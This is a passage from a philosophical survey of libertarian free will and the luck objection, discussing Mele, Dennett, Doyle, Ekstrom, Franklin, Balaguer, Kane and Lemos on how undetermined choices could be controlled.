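Step 6 contradicts step 3, so we must reject the supposition that Bob decided freely. Mele later gave up the word "luck" because it had led his critics into side issues. He now challenges libertarians to explain how Bob had enough control over his decision to deserve blame, given that he did everything he could before noon to make the right decision likely and still made the wrong one.

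### Why this and not that

Step 4 concerns *contrastive explanation*, an explanation of why one thing happened rather than another. We can explain why Bob cheated by his wanting the money. If he had tossed the coin on time, we could have explained that by his wish to do the right thing. But his wanting the money does not explain why he cheated rather than tossing the coin on time, because he wanted it in both worlds.

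Widerker and Schnall say that the difference between two worlds has an explanation if what the agent does in each of them has one. By that standard, a libertarian could deny step 4, because Bob has a reason in each world. But their standard is too easy to meet. When we ask why one of two patients recovered and the other died, we want to know what differed between them. Bob's two worlds are identical before noon, so nothing beforehand can explain the contrast in this stricter sense. Step 4 is true on this reading, but it adds nothing to the claim that the choice was undetermined.

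It therefore matters whether control requires a contrastive explanation. Levy argues that it does, because holding someone responsible for choosing to steal a necklace means holding him responsible for choosing to steal it when he could have left it alone. So an adequate account of responsibility must explain why he chose one over the other. Widerker and Schnall answer that we may need to explain why the thief is *responsible* for stealing rather than refraining, without having to explain why he *stole* rather than refrained. If he knew that stealing was wrong and could have refrained, we would blame him even if we learned that no contrastive explanation existed.

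This answers Levy's argument, since nothing in our practice of blaming people requires the explanation he asks for. But the example assumes that the thief could have refrained, and Mele's challenge was to explain how anyone can have that power over an undetermined choice. Widerker and Schnall add that the thief does not experience his decision as happening to him out of the blue. Clara would not experience hers that way in O3 either, so we cannot use the experience to determine which choices are up to us.

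Levy also argues that libertarian power would be useless when the reasons are not balanced. Suppose someone has better reasons to go to Hawaii than to Colorado. If she uses her power to choose Hawaii, she merely endorses the choice her reasons had already settled. If she uses it to choose Colorado, she acts less rationally, and nothing explains why she chose Colorado rather than Hawaii. Widerker and Schnall reply that reasons can show which option is better without bringing about a choice, so she still had to choose, and could have chosen Colorado or put off deciding.

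Ishtiyaque Haji raises a related worry, which Shabo describes as being about whether the agent has the power to *ensure* one outcome or the other. If ensuring an outcome means making it certain before one chooses, nobody can ensure an undetermined choice, but libertarians never wanted that power. If it means bringing the outcome about by choosing it, then Bob did ensure that he would cheat. Shabo prefers to ask whether an agent can *settle* which of two possible futures becomes actual. This is a better question because it does not require the choice to have been fixed in advance.

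### Efforts and choices

Mele's story may also mislead us about where the indeterminism is. Bob tries his best, but his effort ends in the wrong decision, as if he had thrown a dart and had to wait to see where it landed. Franklin thinks Kane's account encourages this picture because Kane puts the indeterminism between an effort of will and the resulting choice. If everything a person does leaves the outcome open, luck does seem to enter after she has done her part.

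On Franklin's own account, the indeterminism lies between a person's choice and whatever leads up to it that is not itself an action, such as her desires, beliefs and character. These leave open what she will do. Her choice is her first action in the matter, and it may determine everything that follows, leaving nothing to luck after she has acted. Widerker and Schnall similarly say that Bob was still an agent at noon, not an onlooker waiting to see how his efforts would turn out. He decided, perhaps because he changed his mind or gave in to temptation.

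This is a good answer to the picture of the dart, and it fits the difference between an undetermined result of an act and an undetermined act. But the question about the two worlds remains, since everything before Bob's choice is still the same in both. On Franklin's account, a person controls her choice when her reasons and other mental states cause it in the right way, and indeterminism gives her the opportunity to choose otherwise. A compatibilist could accept the first half of this, so the account must also show that the opportunity lets her influence which reasons she acts on.

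Widerker and Schnall instead give a non-causal account, on which a decision is by its nature something a person does. She does not have to cause it, and her reason explains it as the goal she is aiming at. They suspect that Mele wants libertarians to define a free act without mentioning free action, and they think this demand is inappropriate. They may be right that some powers are basic and cannot be defined in simpler terms. But one can ask how Clara's choice in O1 differs from her choice in O3 without asking for a definition. If Widerker and Schnall answer only that she exercises a basic power in O1, they assert that she has control without explaining what it consists in.

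### Small beginnings

Mele, who takes no side between compatibilists and libertarians, offers libertarians his own suggestion in *Free Will and Luck* (2006). He grants that the difference between Bob's two worlds at noon is just a matter of luck, but argues that Bob may still be responsible because he had shaped the odds he faced by how he dealt with earlier temptations, much as Joe had shaped the roulette wheel in his head.

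As with Joe, the difficulty is that Bob's earlier choices were undetermined too, and he had no part in shaping the odds of the earliest ones. Mele answers that Bob made those choices as a small child, and that a small child needs very little control to deserve slight blame. If a four-year-old snatches a toy from his sister, his parents may reasonably scold him, though nobody would hold him as responsible as an adult. If he takes the lesson to heart, he will be less likely to snatch a toy again. On this view, responsibility starts out tiny and grows as a child's choices come to affect the odds of later ones.

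Unlike most of the other replies, this one says what the agent contributes, which is influence over his own future odds. It also explains why we expect more of adults than of children. But the influence may carry early luck forward as well as responsibility. Suppose Mele's roulette wheel starts with two slots, one for resisting temptation and one for giving in, and each outcome adds another slot of its own kind. Probability theorists call this process Pólya's urn. The share of slots for resisting eventually settles, and it is equally likely to do so anywhere between 0 and 1. Two children who began exactly alike could become a man who almost never takes a bribe and a man who almost always does, and their histories would differ only in where the ball landed.

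Mele can say that a real child who thinks about why he was scolded does more than collect slots, as the wheel does. If so, the thinking matters, and it must be up to the child to some small degree whether he does it. Mele is right that a child's first choices need only a little control, but they do need some, and the wheel has none.

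## Could chance act only on what comes to mind before the choice?

Mele's roulette wheel is troubling because the ball lands at the moment of decision, when the person has finished thinking. Two-stage accounts move the chance earlier. In the first stage, chance affects which thoughts occur to someone while she deliberates. In the second, she weighs those thoughts, and her judgment settles what she does. Her choice is still open when she starts to think, but chance plays no part between her judgment and her act.

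### Chicago or Swarthmore

Dennett, although a compatibilist, developed such an account on the libertarians' behalf in 1978. He started from Bertrand Russell's speculation that intelligence might make improbable things happen without breaking the laws of physics. Russell had in mind Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that opens a trap door to fast-moving particles and closes it to slow ones. Dennett also quoted the poet Paul Valéry, who thought inventing anything takes two, one to make up combinations and one to choose among them.

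*On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want* describes Jones, who is finishing a dissertation on Aristotle and has a week to choose between a post at the University of Chicago and one at Swarthmore. She thinks about the salaries, the students, the teaching load and so on. Considerations A to F occur to her, and she accepts the Swarthmore job on the basis of those, knowing that she could have spent longer looking for more considerations. After she phones to accept, consideration G occurs to her, and she says that if she had thought of it earlier she would certainly have chosen Chicago.

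Suppose it was undetermined whether G would occur to her in time. Someone who knew all her beliefs and desires could have predicted only that she would choose Swarthmore if she thought of A to F, and Chicago if she also thought of G. Whichever she chose, she would have had sensible reasons for it. Dennett supposes that we all have a "consideration-generator" whose output is partly undetermined. On his model, we reject some of what it produces as irrelevant, perhaps unconsciously, and reason from the rest.

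If God replayed Jones's week a thousand times, she would go to Chicago in the runs in which she thought of G and to Swarthmore in the others. So if she chose differently in two runs, we could explain why, which we could not do in Alice's case. But we could not explain why she thought of G in one run and not in the other.

### Dennett's reasons

Dennett placed chance before we finish judging what is best, partly by ruling out the later stages. Chance in how we carry out a decision, as with the answer box, is harmless but irrelevant, and chance after we have judged what is best could only spoil the judgment.

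Dennett also thought the model plausible for reasons unrelated to free will. People have to act before they can review everything they believe, and a partly random search may be the most efficient way to avoid Hamlet's indecision. The model also leaves a role for moral education. Critics of libertarianism say that moral education is pointless if it does not determine our moral decisions. On this model, it can make some considerations more likely to occur to us without guaranteeing that they will. Someone brought up to be honest might think more often of the person whom a lie would wrong.

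Dennett's most important reason concerns authorship. Compatibilists tend to picture a decision as a pair of scales, loaded by nature and nurture and tipped by gravity, so the agent seems to be only the place where these influences meet. Dennett contrasts long division with proving a theorem in geometry. A pupil can take pride in a correct division, but a proof is her own in a stronger sense, even if thousands of schoolchildren have found it before her. He thinks we want our moral decisions to be our own in this stronger sense, and that invention is intelligent selection from randomly generated candidates. Jones also makes smaller decisions along the way, such as the decision to stop deliberating, and these add to her sense of being responsible.

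He then admits that none of this requires indeterminism. The generator needs only to be patternless, like a computer's random number generator. The model would work just as well if the considerations that occur to Jones depended on the positions of the planets or on what she had for breakfast. A libertarian can answer that in a deterministic world, long before Jones was born, the past and the laws of nature would have settled that she would not think of G in time. An undetermined generator removes that obstacle, but it is less clear what control this gives her.

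### Ultimate and proximal control

Mele answers that it gives her *ultimate control*, because wholly external events are then never sufficient for her decision. He distinguishes this from *proximal control*, the relatively direct causation of what someone does, as when her judgment about what is best causes her to decide accordingly. Proximal control is compatible with determinism. Mele's proposal, which he called modest libertarianism in 1995 and did not endorse, is meant to secure ultimate control with little or no loss of proximal control.

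Mele chose undetermined events for this purpose that nobody controls anyway. Even in a deterministic world, some beliefs come to mind during deliberation without our controlling whether they do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mele thinks we would lose no significant proximal control if it were undetermined whether those beliefs came to mind. The judgment that follows may then determine the decision. In passages that Information Philosopher's *Alfred Mele's Modest Libertarianism* quotes, he adds that someone might be certain to think of every belief directly relevant to her question, while it remained open whether some indirectly relevant ones would occur to her. That could be enough to leave more than one outcome possible.

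Mele's proposal avoids the loss of control that worries critics of the roulette wheel, but the value of ultimate control is harder to see. Suppose that everything about Jones's choice is deterministic except a device containing radium, which either sends a message mentioning G to her phone or does not. Once the device has acted, events outside her are sufficient for her choice, so she lacks ultimate control. If the device is instead in her brain, where it either makes her think of G or does not, external events are no longer sufficient, so she has ultimate control. Yet in both cases she weighs whatever considerations she happens to get, and it is hard to believe that moving the device makes the choice any more hers.

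### James and Doyle

Robert Doyle, a Harvard astronomer, traces the two-stage idea to the philosopher and psychologist William James. In an 1880 essay, James compared new ideas to the variations on which natural selection works, and described them as "accidental out-births" of an unstable brain. In his 1884 lecture *The Dilemma of Determinism*, he argued that determinists draw their strength from an "antipathy to the idea of chance". Doyle combines these ideas into a theory of free will, and Harvard Magazine's *Robert O. Doyle has a new model of free will* (2012) reports that he named the model after James.

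The combination seems to owe a good deal to Doyle. James's example in the lecture was his own walk home, which could take him along Divinity Avenue or Oxford Street. Both streets were already in his mind, and he left the choice between them to chance.

In *The Two-Stage Model to the Problem of Free Will*, Doyle (2013) proposes his own version, in which a "Micro Mind" produces possibilities and a "Macro Mind" evaluates them. These need not be separate parts of the brain. He thinks earlier versions failed because they needed a single quantum event to occur at just the right place and time. On his account, noise is always present in the brain, which uses it when it needs new ideas and averages it out when it decides. The second stage is "adequately determined", meaning any remaining indeterminism is too slight to matter. If none of the options is good enough, the Macro Mind can send the problem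 back to the Micro Mind for more.

Doyle finds a simple form of the same process in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, an example he takes from the biologist Martin Heisenberg. When its flagella turn clockwise, the bacterium tumbles and ends up facing a random direction. When they turn the other way, it swims forward, and its sensors detect whether conditions are improving. If not, it tumbles again. Doyle calls this behavioural freedom, and holds that human free will evolved from it through better methods of selection.

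The bacterium has both stages, but hardly anyone would say it is responsible for where it swims. The relevant difference between us and the bacterium must therefore lie in how we select. But a person in a deterministic world could also select by reflecting on her values, so the example does not show that human freedom needs chance.

### Once the considerations are in

The philosopher Randolph Clarke, who examined these accounts in 2003 under the name "deliberative", thinks incompatibilists should not accept them. Passages from his book appear in Information Philosopher's *Objections to Two-Stage Models*. If Jones's judgment determines her decision, she can no longer choose Chicago once she has made that judgment. Incompatibilists hold that we cannot choose otherwise when events before our birth determine our decisions, and Clarke sees no reason for them to treat determining events from five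 minutes ago differently.

Libertarians allow that a determined act can be free if the agent's earlier free acts led to it, as Kane says of Luther. But failing to think of G is not something Jones did. Dennett and Mele could require that the thoughts that occur to us be free acts or result from them, but then the same question would arise about those acts, and so on without end. To avoid this regress, they must say that a choice can be free even when the events that determined it include no free act of the agent's. According to Clarke, no other libertarian seems to allow this.

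The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects the difficulty with a rule like Beta. Applied to Jones, the reasoning is as follows:

1. It was not up to Jones that only A to F occurred to her.
2. It was not up to Jones that, if only A to F occurred to her, she would choose Swarthmore.
3. So it was not up to Jones that she chose Swarthmore.

This resembles the Mind argument, but it is harder for a libertarian to resist. Alice's reasons did not determine her choice, so a libertarian could hold that she had a say over which way they would lead her. In Jones's case, the considerations and her settled character do determine the choice, and incompatibilists generally accept that nobody has a say over what determines what. Someone who instead rejects the rule needs another reason to be an incompatibilist.

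Doyle replies that Clarke has wrongly shrunk the decision to an instant. If we count the whole process, from first thought to final choice, Jones could have done otherwise in exactly the circumstances in which she began. This is true in the sense that Chicago was still a possible outcome when she began. But she would have gone there only if G had come to mind, and Kane objects, in a passage that Information Philosopher quotes, that chance thoughts "simply come as they please".

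### Control in the selecting

The best defence is that we control what we do with our thoughts, whatever their origin, just as a card player controls how she plays the cards she is dealt. Mele calls considerations that come to mind by chance "nothing more than input to deliberation". Jones can reject a belief as unwarranted or give a desire little weight. She can also look for further considerations, which makes her more likely to think of one she has missed.

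This answers Hobart, because Jones's choice comes from her values and her assessment of the two jobs, so it is neither a spasm nor the work of a demon. But a deterministic Jones could assess the jobs in the same way. According to a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Clarke holds that free agents must make the difference in the free act itself. Here the difference arises before Jones acts. Clarke also complains that accounts like Mele's place a compatibilist's control in an indeterministic setting and add no further power. Mele doesn't regard this as an objection, since it describes what he set out to do, and he challenges libertarians who want more to show that what they want is coherent.

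Jones may have had more say than this over which considerations occurred to her, if she was able to go on thinking. She could have slept on the matter and might then have thought of G. On van Inwagen's revised definition, she would then have had a choice about whether only A to F occurred to her, and the first step of the argument above would be false. But if her state of mind determined that she would stop when she did, an incompatibilist must say that she was not able to go on. If her state of mind did not determine this, her stopping was undetermined right up to the moment she stopped. In replays from just before that moment, she would sometimes stop and sometimes go on, with nothing beforehand to explain the difference. A two-stage account that relies on the decision to stop therefore needs the kind of undetermined choice it was meant to avoid.

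The second stage may also fail to settle the choice. Alice might think of every relevant consideration and still be torn between lying and telling the truth. Doyle calls such cases "undetermined liberties" and agrees with Kane that someone with good reasons for both options can take responsibility for whichever she chooses. Kane accepts the two-stage model for practical deliberation but thinks that moral and prudential choices need something more. If he is right, Alice's choice needs another explanation.

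### Ekstrom's preferences

In Laura Ekstrom's earlier account, published in 2000, the undetermined event is something the agent does: she forms a preference. Ekstrom (2016) describes the account and explains why she gave it up in *Toward a plausible event-causal indeterminist account of free will*. By "preference" she meant a desire that someone forms or keeps while aiming to want what is good. On this account, our preferences and the beliefs we adopt in aiming at the truth make up our character. An act is free if it comes in the normal way from a preference that the agent was neither coerced nor determined to form. The considerations that occur to the agent cause the preference without determining it, and the preference may then determine the act.

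In Jones's case, this puts the chance later than Dennett did. Even if only A to F occur to her, she might form a preference for either job. Forming a preference is a mental act of hers, whereas G's coming to mind simply happens to her. Ekstrom valued this arrangement because our acts would always flow from our characters, but the past would not have fixed those characters. Alice's problem arises here too, though. If God replayed the moment at which Jones forms her preference, the same considerations would sometimes lead her to prefer Chicago and sometimes Swarthmore.

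Ekstrom gave up the account for a different reason, an objection that Clarke and Pereboom had pressed. If a free act must come from a preference, then forming a preference is free only if it comes from an earlier preference, and nobody has an infinite series of them. She had stopped the regress by not requiring an earlier preference when a preference is formed, so free acts rested on an act that was not free. Forming the preference could have gone otherwise but was not self-determined. The act that followed was self-determined, but it might have been inevitable once the preference was in place, so no single act met both conditions.

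She also came to think that the account excused too much. Someone who takes revenge in a rage, while preferring not to want revenge, does not act on a preference in Ekstrom's sense but may still deserve blame. Ekstrom now holds that reasons of any kind, including ordinary desires, can directly cause a free decision without determining it, so the indeterminism is again at the decision itself.

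## Can the agent's own reasons and efforts control a choice they do not determine?

Ekstrom later moved the indeterminism to the moment of decision, where most event-causal libertarians place it. On the simplest account of this kind, Alice's reasons for honesty cause her to tell the truth, but they might not have. If she had lied, her reasons for lying would have caused the lie. The two sets of reasons need not be equally strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Elena, who has fairly strong reasons for one option and weaker reasons for another. Her stronger reasons prevail, but until she decides, there is a chance that the weaker ones will cause the opposite decision.

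Accounts like this borrow their idea of control from compatibilists. On a widely accepted theory of action, raising an arm differs from a twitch because the person's own beliefs, desires and intentions cause the movement. Her control consists in their causing it in the right way. The words "in the right way" exclude cases like Donald Davidson's example of a climber who wants to save his own life and believes he can do so by letting go of the rope that holds his companion. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief cause his grip to loosen, but he does not let go intentionally. It is hard to say exactly what the right way is, but compatibilists need an answer as much as libertarians do.

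Anscombe's point that causes need not necessitate their effects lets libertarians adopt this theory almost unchanged. Anscombe herself would have objected, because she thought that however we trace the causes of a movement, we can still ask whether the person acted for the sake of an end. Franklin (2018) advises libertarians to start with the most plausible compatibilist theory and add indeterminism at the right point on the way to action, which he places just before the choice. He calls the result *minimal event-causal libertarianism*. Whichever choice Alice makes, her own reasons cause it. If controlling a choice means having one's own reasons cause it, she controls the lie in one replay just as she controls the truthful answer in another.

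It also matters which causes count as the agent's own. Ekstrom said that an agent is her preferences and considered beliefs, together with her faculty for forming them. Clarke objected that these no more make up a human being than the states of her circulatory system do. Ekstrom replies that she is looking for the states whose causing an act counts as the agent's being present and in charge, not offering a theory of what a person is. Pereboom rejects event-causal libertarianism on other grounds, but allows that Ekstrom may well be right that indeterminism need not make a decision accidental or deprive it of a rational explanation.

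### What does the indeterminism add?

Suppose that a second Alice lives in a deterministic world. She has the same reasons as the first Alice, and her reasons for honesty cause her to tell the truth in the same way, except that they could not have failed to do so. If control is causation by one's own reasons, the two have exactly the same amount of control. Indeterminism seems to add a chance of failure but no control. Event-causal libertarians therefore face what philosophers call the *problem of enhanced control*, which is to explain how indeterminism gives an agent more control than the best compatibilist theory provides.

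Franklin thinks that two-stage accounts cannot solve this problem. If Alice never controlled which thoughts occurred to her, leaving them to chance neither reduces nor increases her control. Chance can increase her control only if it comes at the choice itself, where it also seems most likely to reduce it.

Franklin and Ekstrom both answer that indeterminism gives Alice the opportunity to do otherwise. An opportunity differs from a skill, since a good swimmer in the middle of a desert still knows how to swim but has no opportunity to do it. Likewise, the determined Alice may know how to lie, but given the past and the laws of nature, she has no opportunity to lie now. Kane similarly says that a determined agent can exercise her control in only one way, whereas a free agent has *dual control*, which she can exercise in either of two ways.

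A compatibilist will ask why an opportunity should count as control. When both Alices tell the truth, the same reasons cause the same choice, and the first Alice differs only in that she might have lied. An unlocked door makes a prisoner freer because she can decide whether to walk through it. The opportunity to lie would likewise make Alice freer if it were up to her whether to take it. But on the simple account, whether she takes it depends on which of her reasons cause her choice, and she has the same reasons in every replay.

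The libertarian can reply that the choice is something Alice does because her own reasons cause it, and that the remote past has not settled what she will do because she has the opportunity to do otherwise. Anyone who accepts the Consequence Argument will want both conditions. This explains why the indeterminism matters, but the indeterminism only removes an obstacle and gives Alice no new power to select one choice over the other. According to Ekstrom, Clarke concludes that accounts of this kind secure something of value that compatibilist accounts lack, but not the control that would make people deserve praise and blame. Towards the end of his book, Franklin himself reconsiders the assumption that we can explain an agent's doing something entirely in terms of events in her.

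### Torn decisions

Balaguer builds enhanced control into his definition of libertarian freedom. A person has this freedom if at least some of her decisions are undetermined, she makes those decisions herself, and the indeterminism helps to make them hers. Balaguer (2025) explains the last condition in *Sapolsky-Freedom and Libertarian-Freedom* by saying that it is partly because nothing made her choose as she did that we can say she did it.

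Balaguer requires this link because of cases like one he describes, in which a woman's desires leave at most one chance in ten million that she will decide differently. Her decisions would be just as much her own if that chance disappeared. Libertarianism is usually defined as the claim that we are free combined with incompatibilism, but someone could accept both and still give the indeterminism no role. Balaguer therefore thinks the usual definition is too weak.

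To show that the link can hold, Balaguer turns to torn decisions, in which no option strikes the person as best. Most of what we do isn't like this. Someone strolling through a park does not decide to take each step, and many decisions have an obvious answer. Balaguer accepts that all of these may be determined, or nearly so. He thinks we make a few torn decisions a day, such as whether to go for a beer with a friend or carry on working, and occasionally an important one, such as whether to accept a wonderful job in a city we hate. He defines torn decisions by how they feel, so we can know that we make them without knowing whether any are undetermined.

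In Balaguer's example, Ralph feels completely torn between chocolate pie and apple pie and orders chocolate. His decision is *wholly undetermined* if, given the complete state of the world and the laws of nature, each pie had a roughly even chance at the moment of choice and nothing else significantly influenced which one he chose. It may still be determined that he will choose now, that he will not order anything else, and that the chances are even. If an unconscious compulsion had raised the chance of chocolate to 0.8, the decision would have been partly determined and, Balaguer thinks, only partly free.

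Balaguer argues that if Ralph's decision was wholly undetermined, it was free. Ralph chose consciously and on purpose, and his own reasons caused the choice without determining it, so Ralph did it. Nothing outside his reasons and conscious thoughts significantly influenced which pie he chose, so nothing made him do it. Balaguer thinks these two facts together give Ralph control over the choice. The indeterminism guarantees that nothing outside Ralph's conscious thinking has destroyed this control by settling the matter for him, but it does not produce the control. If this is correct, the right kind of indeterminism makes a decision less random, which is the opposite of the usual objection to libertarianism.

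One might object that undetermined quantum events in Ralph's brain, not Ralph, settled which pie he would order. Balaguer, who thinks that decisions are events in the brain, answers that the quantum events were parts of the decision. If they had occurred first and then caused it, the choice would no longer have been open when Ralph made it. Because they were parts of it, we can say that they settled the matter and also that his decision did, just as we can say that a baseball broke a window and also that its particles did. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the quantum events happened before the decision. The replay argument doesn't trouble Balaguer either, since he expects Ralph to order apple pie in about half the replays. He thinks that is what a torn person would do if the decision were his own.

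The step from "Ralph did it" to "Ralph controlled which pie he ordered" needs more support. Ralph's conscious choice settles which pie he orders in every replay, whether he orders apple or chocolate, so the fact that he chooses does not explain how he controls which choice occurs. Pereboom objects that something like causation by the agent himself seems to be missing. Ralph's reasons made either choice possible, and nothing, including Ralph, caused him to choose chocolate rather than apple.

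Balaguer replies that there may be more than one kind of control. Ralph lacks the kind that Pereboom asks for, but he has another, and libertarians need only show that this other kind is worth wanting. Balaguer thinks the question of which kind deserves the name "control" is merely verbal. He says the same about moral responsibility and about what justifies punishment. Each can be understood in a sense that fits Ralph's kind of freedom or in one that requires the kind Pereboom asks for.

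The reply is reasonable about freedom, since there may be several kinds worth having. It is less convincing about punishment. A judge who learns that a sentence is justified in one sense and unjustified in another still has to decide whether to impose it, and a survey of how people use the word "justified" would not help her. Balaguer's account also places the fullest freedom in the choices that a person's reasons do least to settle. He says that when putting off a choice would be worse, the rational thing for a torn person to do is to pick one of the options arbitrarily. That is sensible advice for minor choices, such as which pie to order. Gwen, who has to choose between saving her son and ransoming her daughter, might follow it too, but an arbitrary pick looks more like a substitute for control than an exercise of it.

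### Kane's self-forming actions

Kane bases ultimate responsibility on self-forming actions, the acts by which we make ourselves into the people we are. They occur when we are torn between competing ideas of what we should do or become, as when duty conflicts with ambition. In his favourite example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees someone being assaulted. She wants to stop and help, but she also wants to get to the meeting for the sake of her career.

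Most free choices are not self-forming. *Making Sense of a Free Will that is Incompatible with Determinism* (Kane 2021) calls these choices *will-settled*, because the person's reasons have already settled what she will choose. A self-forming choice is *will-setting*, because her will is not settled until she chooses. She must also be able to make either choice voluntarily, intentionally and rationally. If the businesswoman could help on purpose but could go to her meeting only by mistake, her will would already be set.

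In the 1996 version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the businesswoman makes a single effort to resist temptation. The effort has no exact strength, just as a particle in quantum physics may have no exact position or momentum. So it is undetermined whether her effort will overcome the temptation, as it may be undetermined whether the particle will get through a barrier. If she stops to help, she has succeeded in what she was trying to do. But if she goes to the meeting, we can say only that she did not let her effort succeed, which poorly explains how she controlled that choice.

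Kane therefore has the businesswoman try to make the moral choice and the selfish one at the same time. He supposes that two networks in her brain work in parallel, one fed by her moral motives and the other by her ambition, and that whichever reaches a certain level of activity first produces its choice. The two efforts interfere with each other, and the conflict amplifies small indeterminacies in her brain, so nothing settles in advance which will succeed. Campbell (2024), in *Should Kane Abandon the Symmetry of Efforts of Will?*, points out that Kane needed both efforts because, if the businesswoman were not trying to make the selfish choice, it would look like an accident if she made it.

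Two examples show why Kane thinks trying is important. A disgruntled employee of a nuclear facility puts radioactive material in an executive's desk drawer. Nothing determines whether the executive will get cancer, but if he does, the employee cannot excuse himself by saying it was chance. In the other example, a man arguing with his wife swings his arm down on her favourite glass tabletop, trying to break it. Because of indeterminism in his brain and arm, nothing settles whether the glass will break until he hits it. If it does break, he is clearly to blame, because he succeeded in what he was trying to do. The indeterminism was only an obstacle to his success.

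Kane argues that whichever choice the businesswoman makes, she too has succeeded in something she was trying to do. She therefore has what he calls *plural voluntary control*, the power to bring about either choice voluntarily, on purpose and for her own reasons.

### Objections to the two efforts

People often try to decide whether to do something, but it is less clear what trying to decide *to* do it would be, and trying to make two choices that one knows to be incompatible seems irrational. Ekstrom adds that when two options attract us, we feel ourselves trying to choose between them, not trying to choose each one. Kane can reply that we need not experience the activity of both networks, since we are unaware of much that our brains do in parallel. The charge of irrationality is harder to answer. Someone can sensibly apply for two jobs that she cannot hold together, because the employers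 decide whether to hire her. But the businesswoman makes the decision herself, so her two efforts only get in each other's way.

Clarke and Mele raised a deeper objection. The man is to blame for the broken table only if he freely tried to break it. If a hypnotist had made him try, he would not be to blame for succeeding. Likewise, the businesswoman's efforts can help to make her choice free only if the efforts are free. Kane came to accept that she must be responsible for them, and said that she usually is, because her earlier free choices have shaped the character and motives behind them and because she endorses the choice that results. But a person's first self-forming action has no earlier free choices behind it, and endorsing a choice afterwards cannot make the effort that led to it free. Kane also said that the efforts need only be free by compatibilist standards, a claim that Lemos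 adopts in defending his own account.

Even if both of the businesswoman's efforts are free, their success may still be a matter of chance. Suppose someone rolls a black ball and a white ball at the same moment towards a hole with room for only one, and would be glad to see either go in. Nothing determines which one will. If the black ball drops in, he put it there on purpose, and it would be silly to say that chance filled the hole. But it was not up to him that the black ball went in rather than the white one. The businesswoman seems to be in the same position. The tabletop and desk drawer cases do not show otherwise, because in each the person aims at a single result, so there is no question of how he controlled which of two results occurred.

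Kane once answered the luck argument by saying that if an effort has no exact strength, nobody in another possible world can make *exactly* the same effort, so we cannot compare the two efforts. Haji and Mele replied that the worlds need only be as similar as the indeterminacy allows. The objection can also be made without comparing worlds, because nothing before the businesswoman's choice explains why she made it rather than the other.

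Kane now concedes part of the objection by granting that every self-forming choice has a "residual arbitrariness", because the person's earlier reasons cannot be conclusive. But those reasons can be good enough to make the choice reasonable, and he thinks the arbitrariness shows something important about freedom. He compares the person to a novelist whose heroine faces a crisis. The novelist has not yet developed her character enough to settle what she will do, so he has to make a judgment that draws on her past but does not follow from it. In Kane's view, people who make self-forming choices are both authors of their own stories and characters in them. He calls each such choice a "value experiment" whose justification lies partly in the future. When Huckleberry Finn decides not to hand over Jim, who has escaped from slavery, his values support both options, and on Kane's reading he is deciding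 what sort of person he will be.

This is an attractive description of what hard choices are like. But a novelist has purposes his heroine does not share, such as keeping the plot coherent, and these can guide his judgment when her character does not. Huck has only his own conflicting values, and the comparison does not explain what guides him when those values do not settle the choice.

### One effort at a time

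In his 2021 paper, Kane gave up the two simultaneous efforts. He describes John, a would-be thief taken from van Inwagen. John badly needs money and knows that the church is usually empty on weekday afternoons. He also knows that the money in the poor box helps people who may need it more than he does. As he deliberates, his reasons come to incline him towards stealing, but they are not conclusive. He then makes an effort to choose to steal, against the resistance of his moral motives. This conflict makes it undetermined whether he will succeed, and the stronger his qualms, the more likely the effort is to fail.

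If John's effort succeeds, he chooses to steal, on purpose and for the reasons that inclined him to it. If it fails, he makes no choice at that moment, not even to leave the money alone. He may keep thinking and later make another effort to steal or an effort to refrain, or he may drop the matter without deciding.

John is never trying to do two incompatible things at once, and he is now much more like the man with the tabletop. Kane also thinks the change answers the luck argument, at least when the argument assumes that a person could make opposite choices after exactly the same deliberation. John would choose to leave the money alone only after thinking further.

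Campbell thinks this makes Kane give up too much. At the moment John chooses to steal, he could have failed to choose, but he could not have chosen otherwise. Most libertarians want agents to be able to choose either way given exactly the same past, and Kane himself used to define control as the power both to make a choice happen and to prevent it by making the opposite choice. Failing is not the exercise of a power, and John's failing to choose theft would be no more voluntary than the husband's failing to break the glass. Kane still says people who make self-forming choices have the power to do otherwise, but this now seems to mean that John might make a different choice later in the same deliberation.

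*Libertarianism and Luck* (Haji, 2022) argues that the luck argument applies equally to success and failure. Imagine one world in which John's effort to choose theft succeeds and another, with the same laws and the same past, in which it fails. He makes the same effort and uses the same powers in both, so nothing he does accounts for the difference. The difference can also have large consequences. Suppose God replays the moment 1,000 times and the effort succeeds in 700. In the other 300, John thinks again, and in some of those he decides to leave the money alone. He might deserve some credit for that decision, but he had the chance to make it only because his effort to choose theft had failed.

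Kane's best reply is that the failure comes from within John. His own qualms cause the indeterminism, and if his effort fails, that is a sign that he cares more than he had supposed about the people the money would help. This does distinguish John from Clara when the scientists' device works, since the device has nothing to do with her values. But John's qualms are just as strong in the 700 replays in which he decides to steal, so they make failure possible but don't explain why it occurs in only some replays.

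Kane also rejects the label "event-causal" for his view and calls it "agent-causal/event-causal" instead, though he does not believe in a special kind of causation that only agents exercise. He thinks of an agent as a complex system that guides its own processes towards a goal, using feedback to correct errors. Davidson's climber lacked this guidance, which is why his desire and belief caused only an accident. Kane therefore holds both that John's effort caused his choice and that John caused it, and that neither statement makes the other unnecessary.

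He says that compatibilists need this kind of guidance too, and that a system can have it whether or not its behaviour is determined. So guidance cannot be what indeterminism adds. On Kane's account, indeterminism makes a person less likely to succeed in what she is trying to do. Its benefit has to be that the past has not settled what kind of will she has.

### Giving weight to one's own reasons

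In *The Indeterministic Weightings Model of Libertarian Free Will*, John Lemos (2021) seeks the same benefit without the efforts, defending the kind of account that McCall and Lowe proposed. He borrows Kane's example of Jane, who is deciding where to spend her holiday. She likes the snorkelling and surfing in Hawaii and the mountain views and rafting in Colorado, and at first she values neither set of attractions more than the other. As she deliberates, she gives more weight to one of them, and nothing determines which. This usually settles her choice, though Lemos allows that weakness of will may sometimes lead her to choose the other option at the last moment.

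Lemos argues that this improves on two-stage accounts, in which thoughts simply occur to the agent, because giving weight to a reason is something Jane does intentionally. It may occur to her by chance that there are sharks off Hawaii, but she can then look up how common attacks are, find that they are very rare, and decide to give the sharks little weight. He also thinks his account avoids the problems with Kane's two efforts. Someone who has no settled ranking of her options has good reason to think about how much each consideration should matter, and making a difficult decision often feels like this.

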